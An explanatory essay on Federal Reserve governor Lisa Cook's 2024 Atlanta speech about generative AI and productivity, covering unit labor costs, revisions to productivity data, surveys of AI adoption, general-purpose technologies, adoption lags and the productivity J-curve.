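# Lisa Cook's 2024 speech on artificial intelligence and productivity

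## What was the speech about, and why does productivity matter to a central bank?

Lisa D. Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the speech *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity* in Atlanta on 1 October 2024. She forecast that advances in artificial intelligence would make productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work, grow faster. She attached "substantial uncertainty" to the forecast and did not say how large the gain would be or when it would come.

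The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States and is responsible for controlling inflation. Its main tool, a short-term interest rate, does little to make workers more productive. But productivity, or output per hour, matters to the Fed because how fast pay can rise without pushing up prices depends heavily on how fast productivity is rising. If AI changes productivity growth, it also changes how the Fed should interpret pay growth.

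### The occasion and the speaker

The Fed has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Three of the regional banks (Atlanta, Boston and Richmond) organized the conference, *Technology-Enabled Disruption* (2024). Cook gave the opening keynote, and Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, moderated. Two sessions after lunch covered the theme of her speech, one for managers from Accenture, Microsoft and Siemens and one for academic economists. The rest of the two-day conference covered insurance, credit markets and remote work. It was a research gathering, and Cook gave no hint about the next move in interest rates.

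On 18 September, thirteen days before the speech, the Federal Reserve (2024) announced a cut of half a percentage point in its policy rate, to a range of 4.75 to 5 percent. Cook and ten other members of the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of governors and regional bank presidents that sets the rate, voted for the cut; Michelle Bowman, another governor, preferred a quarter point. Cook explained her vote on 26 September at Ohio State University, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America's Workers?* (2024). Inflation had fallen from a peak of 7 percent in mid-2022 to 2.5 percent over the year to July 2024, while unemployment had risen to 4.2 percent, so high inflation had become less of a risk and job losses more of one.

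Cook worked on the economics of innovation before she joined the Fed. According to the Federal Reserve's biography, *Lisa D. Cook*, she was a professor of economics and international relations at Michigan State University and a research associate at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of academic economists. She had also worked at the Treasury and on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. She joined the Fed's Board of Governors in May 2022, and her current term ends in January 2038. MSUToday, Michigan State's news service, reported when she was nominated that she would be the first Black woman on the Board.

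Cook's research is closely related to the subject of the speech. She studied how investors fund startups with Matt Marx and Emmanuel Yimfor, and she told the Atlanta audience that investors underrate the early prospects of companies with Black or outsider founders. She had also used AI to identify the demographic characteristics of entrepreneurs, as she mentioned in *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior* (2023), an address to the NBER's Toronto conference on the economics of AI. She had spoken at the same conference in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out.

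Cook still sits on the Board, though President Trump has tried to remove her. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he cannot fire her while she contests his administration's unproven allegations of mortgage fraud (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*).

Cook states in her first footnote that the views in the speech are her own and not necessarily those of her colleagues on the rate-setting committee. Fed officials attach this kind of disclaimer to nearly everything. It is worth taking literally here because Cook had one of the committee's twelve votes, and her forecast was not the committee's.

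### From pay to prices

Cook focused mainly on generative AI, which produces new text, images or code in response to prompts. Businesses had been using other kinds of AI for years, for instance to predict what a customer will want to buy. Cook pointed out that the modest productivity growth of recent years therefore already includes whatever those older systems contributed. She hoped for more from generative AI because she thought it was likely to become a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy. She expected the gains to come only after long lags.

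Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which together go by the name of the dual mandate. The Fed interprets stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year over the longer run. Cook's argument about AI and prices runs through two statistics that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2024), publishes every quarter. One is labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. The other is unit labor costs, the labor cost of one unit of output, which the bureau calculates by dividing hourly compensation by labor productivity. (Compensation includes benefits and employers' payroll taxes as well as wages.)

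Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and makes 20 units an hour, so the labor cost of each unit is $2.00. Pay then rises 4 percent, to $41.60 an hour.

- If output per hour goes up 1.5 percent, the worker makes 20.3 units, and the labor cost of each is about $2.05. That is a rise of about 2.5 percent.
- If output per hour goes up 2.7 percent, the worker makes 20.54 units, and the labor cost of each is just under $2.03. That is a rise of about 1.3 percent.

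Subtraction gives nearly the same answers (4 minus 1.5, and 4 minus 2.7), and economists usually just subtract when growth rates are this small. The worker gets the same raise in both cases. But considering labor costs alone, an employer who wants to keep the same profit on each unit has to raise the price about twice as much in the first case as in the second.

If the Fed wants unit labor costs to rise no faster than its 2 percent inflation goal, pay can grow about 3.5 percent a year when productivity grows 1.5 percent, and about 4.7 percent when productivity grows 2.7 percent. This is what Cook meant by "higher wage growth consistent with stable prices". A central banker therefore can't judge pay growth without considering productivity growth. Pay growth of 4.5 percent would be a warning sign if productivity grew 1.5 percent but harmless if it grew 2.7 percent, and the two cases call for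 different interest rates.

Cook did not draw any conclusion about interest rates from this. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair in 2026, has gone further. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh has promoted AI as a technology that could make the economy more efficient and so let it grow without worsening inflation. In that scenario, the Fed could lower rates.

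Over a year or two, however, slow growth in unit labor costs doesn't guarantee low inflation, because prices also cover profits, depreciation, interest, taxes and other non-labor payments, which can move independently. In the year to mid-2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates for the business sector, labor costs per unit of output rose only 0.5 percent, but all other payments per unit rose 4.0 percent, and prices rose 2.1 percent. The link is more dependable over longer periods, because the non-labor share of a price can't keep growing faster than the labor share forever. Cook appropriately limited her claim, saying that faster productivity growth "could help constrain unit labor costs and inflation in the long run".

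### Where the 1.5 and 2.7 percent come from

Both productivity rates in the example come from the speech. Cook said output per hour had grown by roughly 1.5 percent a year, on average, since the high-tech boom ended in the early 2000s. Over the year to the second quarter of 2024 it grew by 2.7 percent, a rate she said would have fitted in well during that boom.

The small gap between these growth rates compounds over time. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 percent a year and in about 26 years at 2.7 percent. Over a forty-year career, the slower rate raises output per hour by about 80 percent, while the faster rate nearly triples it. Real pay tends to follow productivity over the long run, so productivity growth is a large part of what determines how much better off a generation is than its parents.

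One of these figures is an average over two decades, though, while the other covers a single year, and productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the 2.7 percent on 1 August 2024. According to the same release, output per hour had grown 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, which matches Cook's figure, and 2.1 percent a year since 1947. From the end of 2019 to mid-2024 it had grown 1.6 percent a year, barely above the 2007–2019 rate even with the strong recent year included. Productivity had fallen 1.9 percent in 2022, on the figures then current, so a good part of the 2.7 percent looks like a recovery from that fall. The 2.7 percent was weak evidence for a new trend, and weaker still for an effect of AI. Cook did not claim that AI had caused the faster growth.

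Statisticians revise productivity figures whenever they get better data on output, hours or pay, and the figures for the year to mid-2024 have since changed more than usual. Bloomberg's *US Productivity Picks Up While Labor Cost Growth Moderates* (2024) treated the August release as further evidence that inflationary pressure was fading. That was a fair reading at the time, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that unit labor costs had risen only 0.5 percent over the year, the lowest rate since 2019. On 7 November, five weeks after the speech, the bureau's next quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2024) incorporated a revision of the national accounts. Productivity growth for the year to mid-2024 fell to 2.4 percent. The revision to hourly pay growth was larger, from 3.2 to 5.7 percent, and it raised the growth in unit labor costs too.

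The estimate had changed again by June 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly rates compounded to productivity growth of about 3.2 percent for the same twelve months, higher than the figure Cook used.

| Estimate made in | Output per hour | Hourly compensation | Unit labor costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| November 2024 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

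*Percent growth over the year to the second quarter of 2024, US nonfarm businesses. The last row compounds four quarterly rates.*

Cook's 2.7 percent figure for productivity growth has held up well and, if anything, was too low. The reassuring 0.5 percent estimate of labor cost growth that came with it was revised to 3.2 percent and then to 2.2 percent. Anyone who had set interest rates based on the August number would have been relying on a pay estimate that was off by more than two percentage points. The November revision barely changed price growth over the year in the business sector, from 2.1 to 2.0 percent, but it did change the estimate of how much of each price went to labor and how much to everything else.

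Cook said that productivity is hard to measure as it happens. She recalled that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair in the 1990s, spotted the gains from information technology long before they appeared in the data. His example could encourage a central banker who expects a boom, but the revisions to the figures for Cook's own reference year show that the data can mislead in either direction.

### Two earlier speeches

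The Atlanta speech was Cook's third on AI in just over a year, and she presented it as a continuation of the other two. Her Toronto speech, on 22 September 2023, set out the general argument that generative AI was a promising candidate for a general-purpose technology, that firms would see the full benefit only after investing in things like training and reorganization, and that the pace would depend on choices by workers, managers and policymakers. She also explained there, in almost the same words she later used in Atlanta, why she took up the subject as a central banker: technology that makes workers more productive allows faster wage growth with stable prices, and the resulting adjustment in the labor market can affect maximum employment.

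The Ohio State address, five days before Atlanta, dealt with that second half of the mandate. Cook proposed three questions to ask about any job: how many of its tasks AI can do well enough, whether AI helps the worker or replaces them, and how much more of the product people will buy once it gets cheaper. The answer to the third can reverse what the first two suggest. For example, programmers' work is highly exposed to AI, but if coding assistants cut the cost of software and demand for it rises more than proportionally, programmers could work more hours in total.

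In Atlanta, Cook turned to what happens inside firms when they adopt AI and what that means for prices. She introduced unit labor costs, which neither of the earlier speeches mentions, and the hope that rising productivity would counteract inflation.

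## Why did Cook expect generative AI to spread across the economy?

In Toronto in 2023, Cook asked whether AI is "just another app or something more profound", by which she meant a general-purpose technology. Electricity is the standard example. It reached nearly every industry and raised productivity for decades because people kept improving it and inventing devices that used it. If generative AI is also a general-purpose technology, it should spread well beyond the businesses that use it now.

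### What counts as a general-purpose technology

In *AI*, a speech to NBER economists, Cook (2025) traced the idea of a general purpose technology to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). They modeled one technology, such as the semiconductor, and the many industries that build products on it. When chips improve, a hearing-aid maker gets more out of its research because it can design devices that were impossible before. The new hearing aids enlarge the market for chips, and sales to that larger market pay for further improvements. This loop can run too slowly because both companies invest less than would be best for the economy. The chipmaker doesn't collect most of the profit from better hearing aids, and the hearing-aid maker doesn't collect the benefit that its orders bring to other chip users.

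Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), compared electricity with information technology on three criteria: how widely each spread, how much it improved and how much invention it led to. Electricity spread more evenly across industries, while computers got cheaper much faster. The criteria have no fixed threshold, and a technology can do well on one and only moderately on another.

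In 2023, Cook used Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition of a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, improves steadily over a long period and makes research and development more productive. In Atlanta, she described it as a technology that reaches the whole economy, keeps getting better and "sparks downstream innovation". This last criterion is looser than the earlier one about research and development. The electric motor sparked downstream innovation, such as the vacuum cleaner, by giving engineers something new to build with. A microscope makes research itself more productive, but few people outside laboratories need one. Cook hoped that generative AI would both lead to new products and make research more productive.

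Cook also became more confident that AI would be a general-purpose technology. She thought generative AI was "promising" as one in 2023 and "likely" to become one in 2024, and by July 2025 she saw AI as the next one.

### Wide use: 5.5 percent or 72 percent?

Cook's case for wide use in 2023 was based mostly on generative AI's potential. She argued that it makes communication more efficient and that nearly all human activities involve communication. She also cited an estimate that 80 percent of American workers would see at least some of their tasks change.

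By the time of the Atlanta speech, Cook had surveys of actual AI use. She told the audience that only a small share of firms used AI, but that other surveys found wider adoption. A footnote cited estimates of 5.5 percent of firms from the Census Bureau and 72 percent from the consulting firm McKinsey.

| | Census Bureau | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | US businesses with employees, mostly small, each counting once | 1,363 people at organizations around the world |
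| Question | Did the business use AI "in producing goods or services"? | Does the organization use AI in at least one business function? |
| Time window | Previous two weeks | No fixed period |
| Date | August 2024 | Early 2024 |
| Result | 5.5 percent | 72 percent |

(Cook dated the McKinsey figure to August 2024, but McKinsey's *Gen AI casts a wider net* gives early 2024 for the survey.)

Differences in firm size can't explain much of this gap. A large organization is more likely to have at least one person who uses AI, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. But Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Census results by firm size, and even in September 2025, a year after the speech, only about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported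 using AI.

The wording of the question matters more. The Census Bureau originally wanted to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover AI "in any of its business functions", which is close to what McKinsey asks. Allen's growth figures imply that just under 10 percent of firms were using AI in September 2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, the rate started at about 17 percent in November, and among the largest firms it was about 30 percent by early 2026. Counting only large firms and asking a broader question therefore raises the rate from 5.5 percent to perhaps 30, but that increase also includes more than a year of growth in AI use.

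The two-week window probably accounts for little. Allen reports that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, and 35 percent had done so in the previous week. Most workers who use it do so often enough to be counted in a short window.

Most of the gap must then come from who answered the surveys and how the questions prompted them. Cook described McKinsey's sample as a convenience sample, meaning McKinsey did not draw its respondents at random. People who agree to take a survey about AI may well work at organizations that are unusually interested in it. Detailed questions also help respondents remember which technologies they use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* gives this as one reason the Census Bureau, which asks a single general question, finds less adoption than a European survey that lists eight specific technologies.

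Cook was right to lead with the Census result for the share of American businesses using AI, but it is a poor guide to how many people work at such businesses, because large firms employ most of the workforce. Allen cites a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey of executives in which firms employing 78 percent of the workforce used some form of AI, counting robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI. Firms employing 54 percent of the workforce used language models.

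### Faster than the personal computer?

Cook's other evidence on adoption came from a survey of workers rather than firms. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), published eight days before the speech, reported that 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, and that 28.1 percent of workers used it for their jobs. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI to an online survey with the same structure as the government's monthly labor force survey. The online panel is not a random sample, so they set recruitment targets for different groups and weighted the answers to match the government's figures.

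Because Bick and his coauthors copied the official survey, they could compare the spread of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet. In October 1984 the government had asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", and they asked almost the same question about generative AI. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI had reached nearly 40 percent of adults after two years, compared with about 20 percent for the internet after two years and for the PC after three.

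This was the basis for Cook's statement in Atlanta that generative AI was spreading faster than the internet and personal computers had. That comparison combined use at home and at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming separated the two in a February 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which pooled two surveys with more than 10,000 respondents. Generative AI had reached 26 percent of workers at work after two years, compared with 25 percent for computers after three. They judged these speeds to be about the same, but found that generative AI had spread clearly faster outside work. In July 2025, Cook accordingly said that generative AI was spreading faster than the PC had outside work and at a similar pace in the workplace.

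That correction matters because using a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't raise output per hour. But the authors have since revised their estimates upward, and their current series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows work use at 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 instead of the original 28. In the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they conclude that generative AI spread faster than the PC at work too. The 1984 figure probably also overstates PC use, since some of those workers were using terminals of older machines unrelated to the IBM PC.

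The speed of adoption overstates how much people use generative AI compared with PCs, because anyone can try ChatGPT for free in a minute. An office that bought PCs in 1984 spent a lot of money and presumably meant to use them. Bick and his coauthors estimated that workers were using generative AI during only 1 to 5 percent of all work hours in late 2024.

### Adoption by late 2026

Both surveys have continued, and both show wider use. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of Census results, shows the share of all businesses using AI rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. An executive order then required the Census Bureau to reword its question again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison wondered whether this would disturb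 the results. So far there has been no visible disruption, with a rate of 25.0 percent for the two weeks to 1 November. These figures can't be compared with Cook's 5.5 percent, which came from the narrower question.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives Bick and his coauthors' results for August 2026, when 60.8 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. That month, 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs, down from 45.2 percent in the second quarter, and it was in use during 5.3 percent of work hours. One low reading doesn't establish a decline, especially since the share of workers using it for their jobs also dipped in late 2024 and then rose for six quarters in a row. But the August share was only about three percentage points higher than a year earlier.

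Other estimates of AI adoption are higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

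Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did with the help of generative AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study (2026), at least a fifth of workers used it in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half used it in only 40 percent. Generative AI is therefore already used in nearly every kind of work, which matters most for Cook's argument on this test, though it takes up a small part of the working week almost everywhere.

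### Steady improvement

In 2023, Cook treated continued progress in AI as an open question. She compared it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Hundreds of scientists and engineers had to solve seemingly intractable problems for each new generation of chips, she said, though from a distance the trend looks like a law of nature. Progress in AI would likewise depend on people continuing to find better model designs, data and computing methods.

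Cook's main example in Atlanta was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high school students, where AI had reached silver-medal standard in 2024. Within a year, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 contest.

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, and Cook also reported that some observers thought the finite supply of good text was beginning to limit the models. Her source was an article from the week before ChatGPT came out. She expected later gains to come from adapting AI to particular uses with firms' proprietary data.

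A shortage of new text should first slow progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Under the usual scaling laws, the model's prediction error, called loss, falls predictably as developers add text and computing power, but each further reduction takes a larger increase than the last. Models can also improve after pretraining, for instance by practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check, which takes much less human writing. In July 2025, Cook reported that the top scores on an index of benchmark tests had almost doubled in 12 months. The supply of human writing is finite, but developers have evidently found ways to keep improving their models despite that.

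Cook's 2023 definition requires a technology to improve over a long period. On the evidence so far, generative AI meets this criterion more easily than the others, though only four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, whereas engineers improved electric motors over decades.

### Further invention

In 2023 Cook saw two ways generative AI could help researchers. It could speed up routine work such as literature reviews and writing. More ambitiously, it could find patterns in data and earlier research and propose hypotheses that might not have occurred to anyone. By July 2025 she was describing the likely result as an "increased arrival rate of ideas".

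She cited Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues, whose *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) explains why this test matters so much for growth. Its subtitle compares generative AI to a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour permanently, but once everyone had one, growth in output per hour went back to normal. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept growth up for longer because it led to one new invention after another. The microscope did so by making research more productive. Baily and his colleagues found signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

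*AlphaEvolve* (2025), a paper by Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives an example of AI as a tool for discovery. It describes an AI system that writes and tests programs in search of better algorithms. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Computers constantly multiply grids of numbers, including when they run AI models.

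Mathematics, however, is close to the best case for AI. A proof needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory, and a computer can often check it. Someone who wants to sell a new drug or battery still has to wait for physical tests, however quickly the ideas arrive. There is less evidence of the downstream products and businesses that Cook mentioned in 2024, although Allen cites research that found a jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, just after ChatGPT was released.

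### The smartphone objection

Cook acknowledged that generative AI might add only modestly to productivity growth. She noted that people live much of their lives on smartphones, which almost no one used 20 years earlier, and that businesses were already using earlier kinds of AI, yet productivity had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year. Generative AI might make "a similar, incremental contribution" or a larger one, and she did not claim to know which.

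Suppose, for illustration, that smartphones, earlier AI and similar technologies supplied 0.3 percentage points of that 1.5 percent growth. If generative AI also supplies 0.3 points while the older technologies stop contributing, growth stays at 1.5 percent. Even a useful and popular new technology speeds up growth only if it contributes more than is lost from older ones.

Earlier AI is a weak precedent for the spread of generative AI across the economy. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found from the Census survey that only 3.7 percent of businesses were using AI of any kind to produce goods or services in September 2023. Some of those businesses were very large, and the survey's narrow question missed some use, but AI was still too rare to show much about its effects once it is everywhere.

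The smartphone is a more serious problem for Cook's argument. Smartphones spread to almost everyone, improved every year and gave rise to whole industries of apps, so they did well on the criteria she applied to generative AI. Productivity growth might have been even slower without them, but they produced no visible boom. People also adopted smartphones largely for personal use, which is where generative AI had its clearest early lead over the PC. Fast adoption is therefore weak evidence for faster productivity growth, and Cook's surveys are much better evidence for her claim that AI will spread than for her forecast that productivity will accelerate. That forecast depends more on what AI does for research, which smartphones never helped much.

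## Why would productivity gains come long after the technology?

Cook expected a delay because she thought firms, workers and policymakers have to decide what to do with an invention before it can raise productivity. She compared AI to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine that once beat Benjamin Franklin with a human chess master hidden inside. With AI too, she said, "the human inside the machine is still in charge". The comparison is a little odd, since the Turk was a fraud and a phone can now beat the best human players, but Cook was talking about the whole economy, whose output depends on how millions of firms, households and officials respond to AI.

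Central bankers use the phrase "long and variable lags" for the time between a change in interest rates and its effect on the economy. Cook applied it to AI, attributing the lags to the time it takes to adapt the technology to each firm, reorganize work around it, and move workers and money to the firms that use it best.

### Adapting AI to each firm

A firm that buys a new technology often has to do some inventing before the purchase raises productivity. Cook cited a 1996 paper on business computing in which Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called this co-invention. A bank that licenses a language model, for instance, has to work out which letters the model may draft, who checks them and how the model gets access to account records. The model's developer can't do most of this because it doesn't know how the bank works.

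Cook's example was GitHub, which hosts programmers' code. It built Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code, on technology from OpenAI. According to Cook, a Harvard Business School case study by Frank Nagle and colleagues describes the experiments, false starts, management problems and substantial expense involved. As a software company, GitHub was better prepared than most businesses, so a hospital or a trucking company should expect more trouble.

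Suppliers can shorten the lag for their customers when many of them need roughly the same thing. GitHub did the work once and sold the result as Copilot, which programmers elsewhere could install without repeating that work.

In July 2025, Cook added a reason for delay, drawing on the Fed's own experience with AI. Some prompting methods that worked well on older models had become unnecessary with newer ones. An organization that had trained all its staff in those methods would have wasted part of the effort, so it makes sense to be selective while the technology is changing quickly. Rapid improvement can therefore discourage firms from making the investments that AI requires.

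### Reorganizing the work

Electric power is the usual precedent for a long lag. In Toronto, Cook cited Paul David's 1990 paper on the dynamo, which came into use in the United States in the 1890s but did not raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange them in the order of the work.

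Data is often the obstacle in a modern company. Cook said AI might find ways to run a firm more efficiently if it had information from every department, but departments keep their data in different formats and restrict who can see it. She mentioned one prominent technology firm that had required its employees to open up all their data sets and connect them. She doubted that every firm could or should go that far. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to restrict access to patients' records.

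Reorganization also changes what each worker does. Cook treated a job as a bundle of tasks, some of them hard to automate. At an advertising firm, AI might draft the text and images for a campaign, but people would still meet the client, revise the draft, present it and judge whether the campaign had worked. She therefore found it hard to imagine whole jobs becoming redundant.

Her argument is weaker than it looks, because firms can rearrange tasks between workers. If ten people do the same job and AI takes over 40 percent of their tasks, the remaining tasks are enough for only six people. Unless the firm sells more or finds new things for the other four to do, their jobs could disappear, even though AI can't do any of the ten jobs completely.

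In her speech at Ohio State, Cook cited research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced agents improved most. The assistant suggested responses based on earlier conversations, so new agents could learn faster.

A gain like this seems possible without decades of reorganization in customer support, which is an easy case because the company already has records of past conversations and can count the issues its agents resolve. Even there, faster agents don't automatically make a company more productive. At the higher speed, agents need about 12 percent fewer hours to resolve the same number of issues. If the company keeps all its agents on the same shifts and customers don't ask for more help, the agents have more time between conversations, and output per hour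 stays the same. The company benefits only when it uses that time for something else or pays for fewer hours.

Cook cited a 2024 New York Fed survey in which very few firms that had adopted AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, and many planned to retrain their staff. The survey covered only New York and northern New Jersey, but Texas firms gave similar answers. Workers were more worried. In a Microsoft and LinkedIn report that year, 45 percent of knowledge workers were afraid that AI would replace them. The low number of layoffs was reassuring for workers, but it is also what one would expect if firms had not yet changed much.

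### Moving workers and money to better firms

Some firms will use AI much better than others, and national productivity depends partly on how many people work at the better ones. Suppose 50 people work at a firm where each makes 10 units an hour and another 50 work at a firm where each makes 20. The average is 15. If 20 people move from the first firm to the second, the average rises 13 percent, to 17, although neither firm has improved.

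Business dynamism is the entry and exit of firms and the movement of resources between them. Cook cited a finding by Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and coauthors that its contribution to productivity had shrunk in the years before the pandemic. If that weakness persists, the firms that use AI best will grow slowly and the national gains will take longer.

Cook hoped that dynamism was recovering, because Americans had been starting many more businesses. Decker and Haltiwanger had found that high-tech industries accounted for a large share of the increase over the previous three years. She said one might "speculate" about a connection with AI. But the surge began before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI can't have started it.

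New firms have fewer old practices to get rid of, so they can organize their data and jobs around AI from the start. Established firms have more money, and Cook said they might be better able to pay for training AI models. She put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, which is now out of date. Her source, a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues, estimated that the cost had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

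Most businesses never need to train a large AI model, because they can pay to use someone else's. The cost of training is therefore much more of a barrier to competing with OpenAI or Google than to using AI. An ordinary established firm's bigger advantage is the data from its own operations, which a new competitor usually can't buy. The firms with the most useful data may therefore be slow to reorganize, and firms organized for AI may have little data to use it on.

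### The productivity J-curve

In the delays described so far, firms really are not yet producing more. Mismeasurement can also make gains appear late. Cook did not discuss this problem by name in Atlanta, but in Toronto she had cited a paper on the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first understates and later overstates true productivity.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) opens with the economist Robert Solow's complaint in 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The paper attributes this to the complementary investments that a general-purpose technology needs, such as training and new business processes. These investments create intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. Official statistics count some of it, such as software,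 but miss much of the rest.

The mistake enters through the standard formula for growth accounting:

*Output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labor's share × labor growth) + growth in total factor productivity*

The shares are the fractions of the value of output that go to capital and to labor. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth that measured capital and labor don't account for. Suppose capital's share is 40 percent and labor's is 60 percent. If capital grows 3 percent and hours grow 1 percent, they account for 1.8 percentage points of output growth (1.2 plus 0.6). If output grows 3 percent, the other 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity.

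When firms build intangible capital that statisticians don't count, measured growth in output and total factor productivity is too low. Later, that capital helps produce things that statisticians do count. Because the capital is still missing from measured capital, its contribution is counted as total factor productivity growth, making the measured figure too high.

An example shows how large the distortion can be. A firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. In the second year, it has 10 of them build data systems instead. In the third year, those 10 return to their old work, and all 100 use the systems to make 120 units.

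| | Units made | Output with the systems counted at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 | 120 | 120 |

*The systems cost a year's work by 10 people, who would otherwise have made 10 units.*

Measured output per worker falls 10 percent and then jumps 33 percent. If the data systems are counted as output, it stays flat and then rises 20 percent. Both methods give the same total gain over the two years, so the measurement error changes only the timing. Part of the 20 percent is the return on the data systems rather than total factor productivity growth.

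Counting the systems correctly would solve only part of the problem for a central bank. In the second year the firm pays 100 workers but has only 90 units to sell. If pay is unchanged, the labor cost of each unit sold is 11 percent higher than before. In the third year it is 17 percent lower than at the start. Cook hoped that productivity gains would counter inflation, but the investment phase can add to inflationary pressure, even if workers are just as productive as before.

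Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated the hidden capital from stock prices. If investors value a company at much more than its measured assets cost, the difference may be the value of things like trained staff and better processes. In the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they found that counting the intangible capital connected with computer hardware and software put total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017, up from 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Official growth was therefore too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. This correction is meaningful but too small to turn the slow growth of those years into a boom. They also found that AI's own effect on measured productivity was "small but growing".

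The method depends on investors valuing companies roughly correctly. If they are too optimistic about technology companies, some of what looks like hidden capital is only an inflated share price. This is a particular problem during an investment boom, when it would be most useful to know how much hidden capital firms are building.

Cook's story about Alan Greenspan involves a related measurement problem. In the 1990s, Greenspan noticed that profits were holding up even though pay was rising and prices were not rising much. He correctly inferred that workers were producing more per hour than the official data showed, since the pattern was otherwise hard to explain. But his evidence concerned goods and services that firms were already selling, whereas the output missed early in a J-curve is investment inside firms, which does not yet hold down prices. Greenspan also made his observation roughly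 three decades into the computer era, so his success does not suggest that the gains from AI will come quickly.

### What firms have done with AI since

Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for a J-curve among American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They found that AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run, mainly at older businesses. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, but this result leaves out adopters that failed. The study is the most direct evidence for Cook's argument, although its data predate ChatGPT. The losses at older businesses also fit her point that new firms have fewer old practices to overcome.

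Software is a better place to look for effects of generative AI. Cook had told her Ohio State audience about two experiments with coding assistants. In one, the assistant halved the time a small programming project took. In the other, programmers with an assistant submitted 20 percent more requests a week to add code to a project. Both experiments measured programmers' work, not how much more software reaches users.

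When AI speeds up coding, software releases may rise much less, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed for each release, and AI halves that time. The other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, takes as long as before, so the team can release only 20 percent more software. To release much more, it has to speed up the rest of the process too, and Cook expected that reorganization to take a long time.

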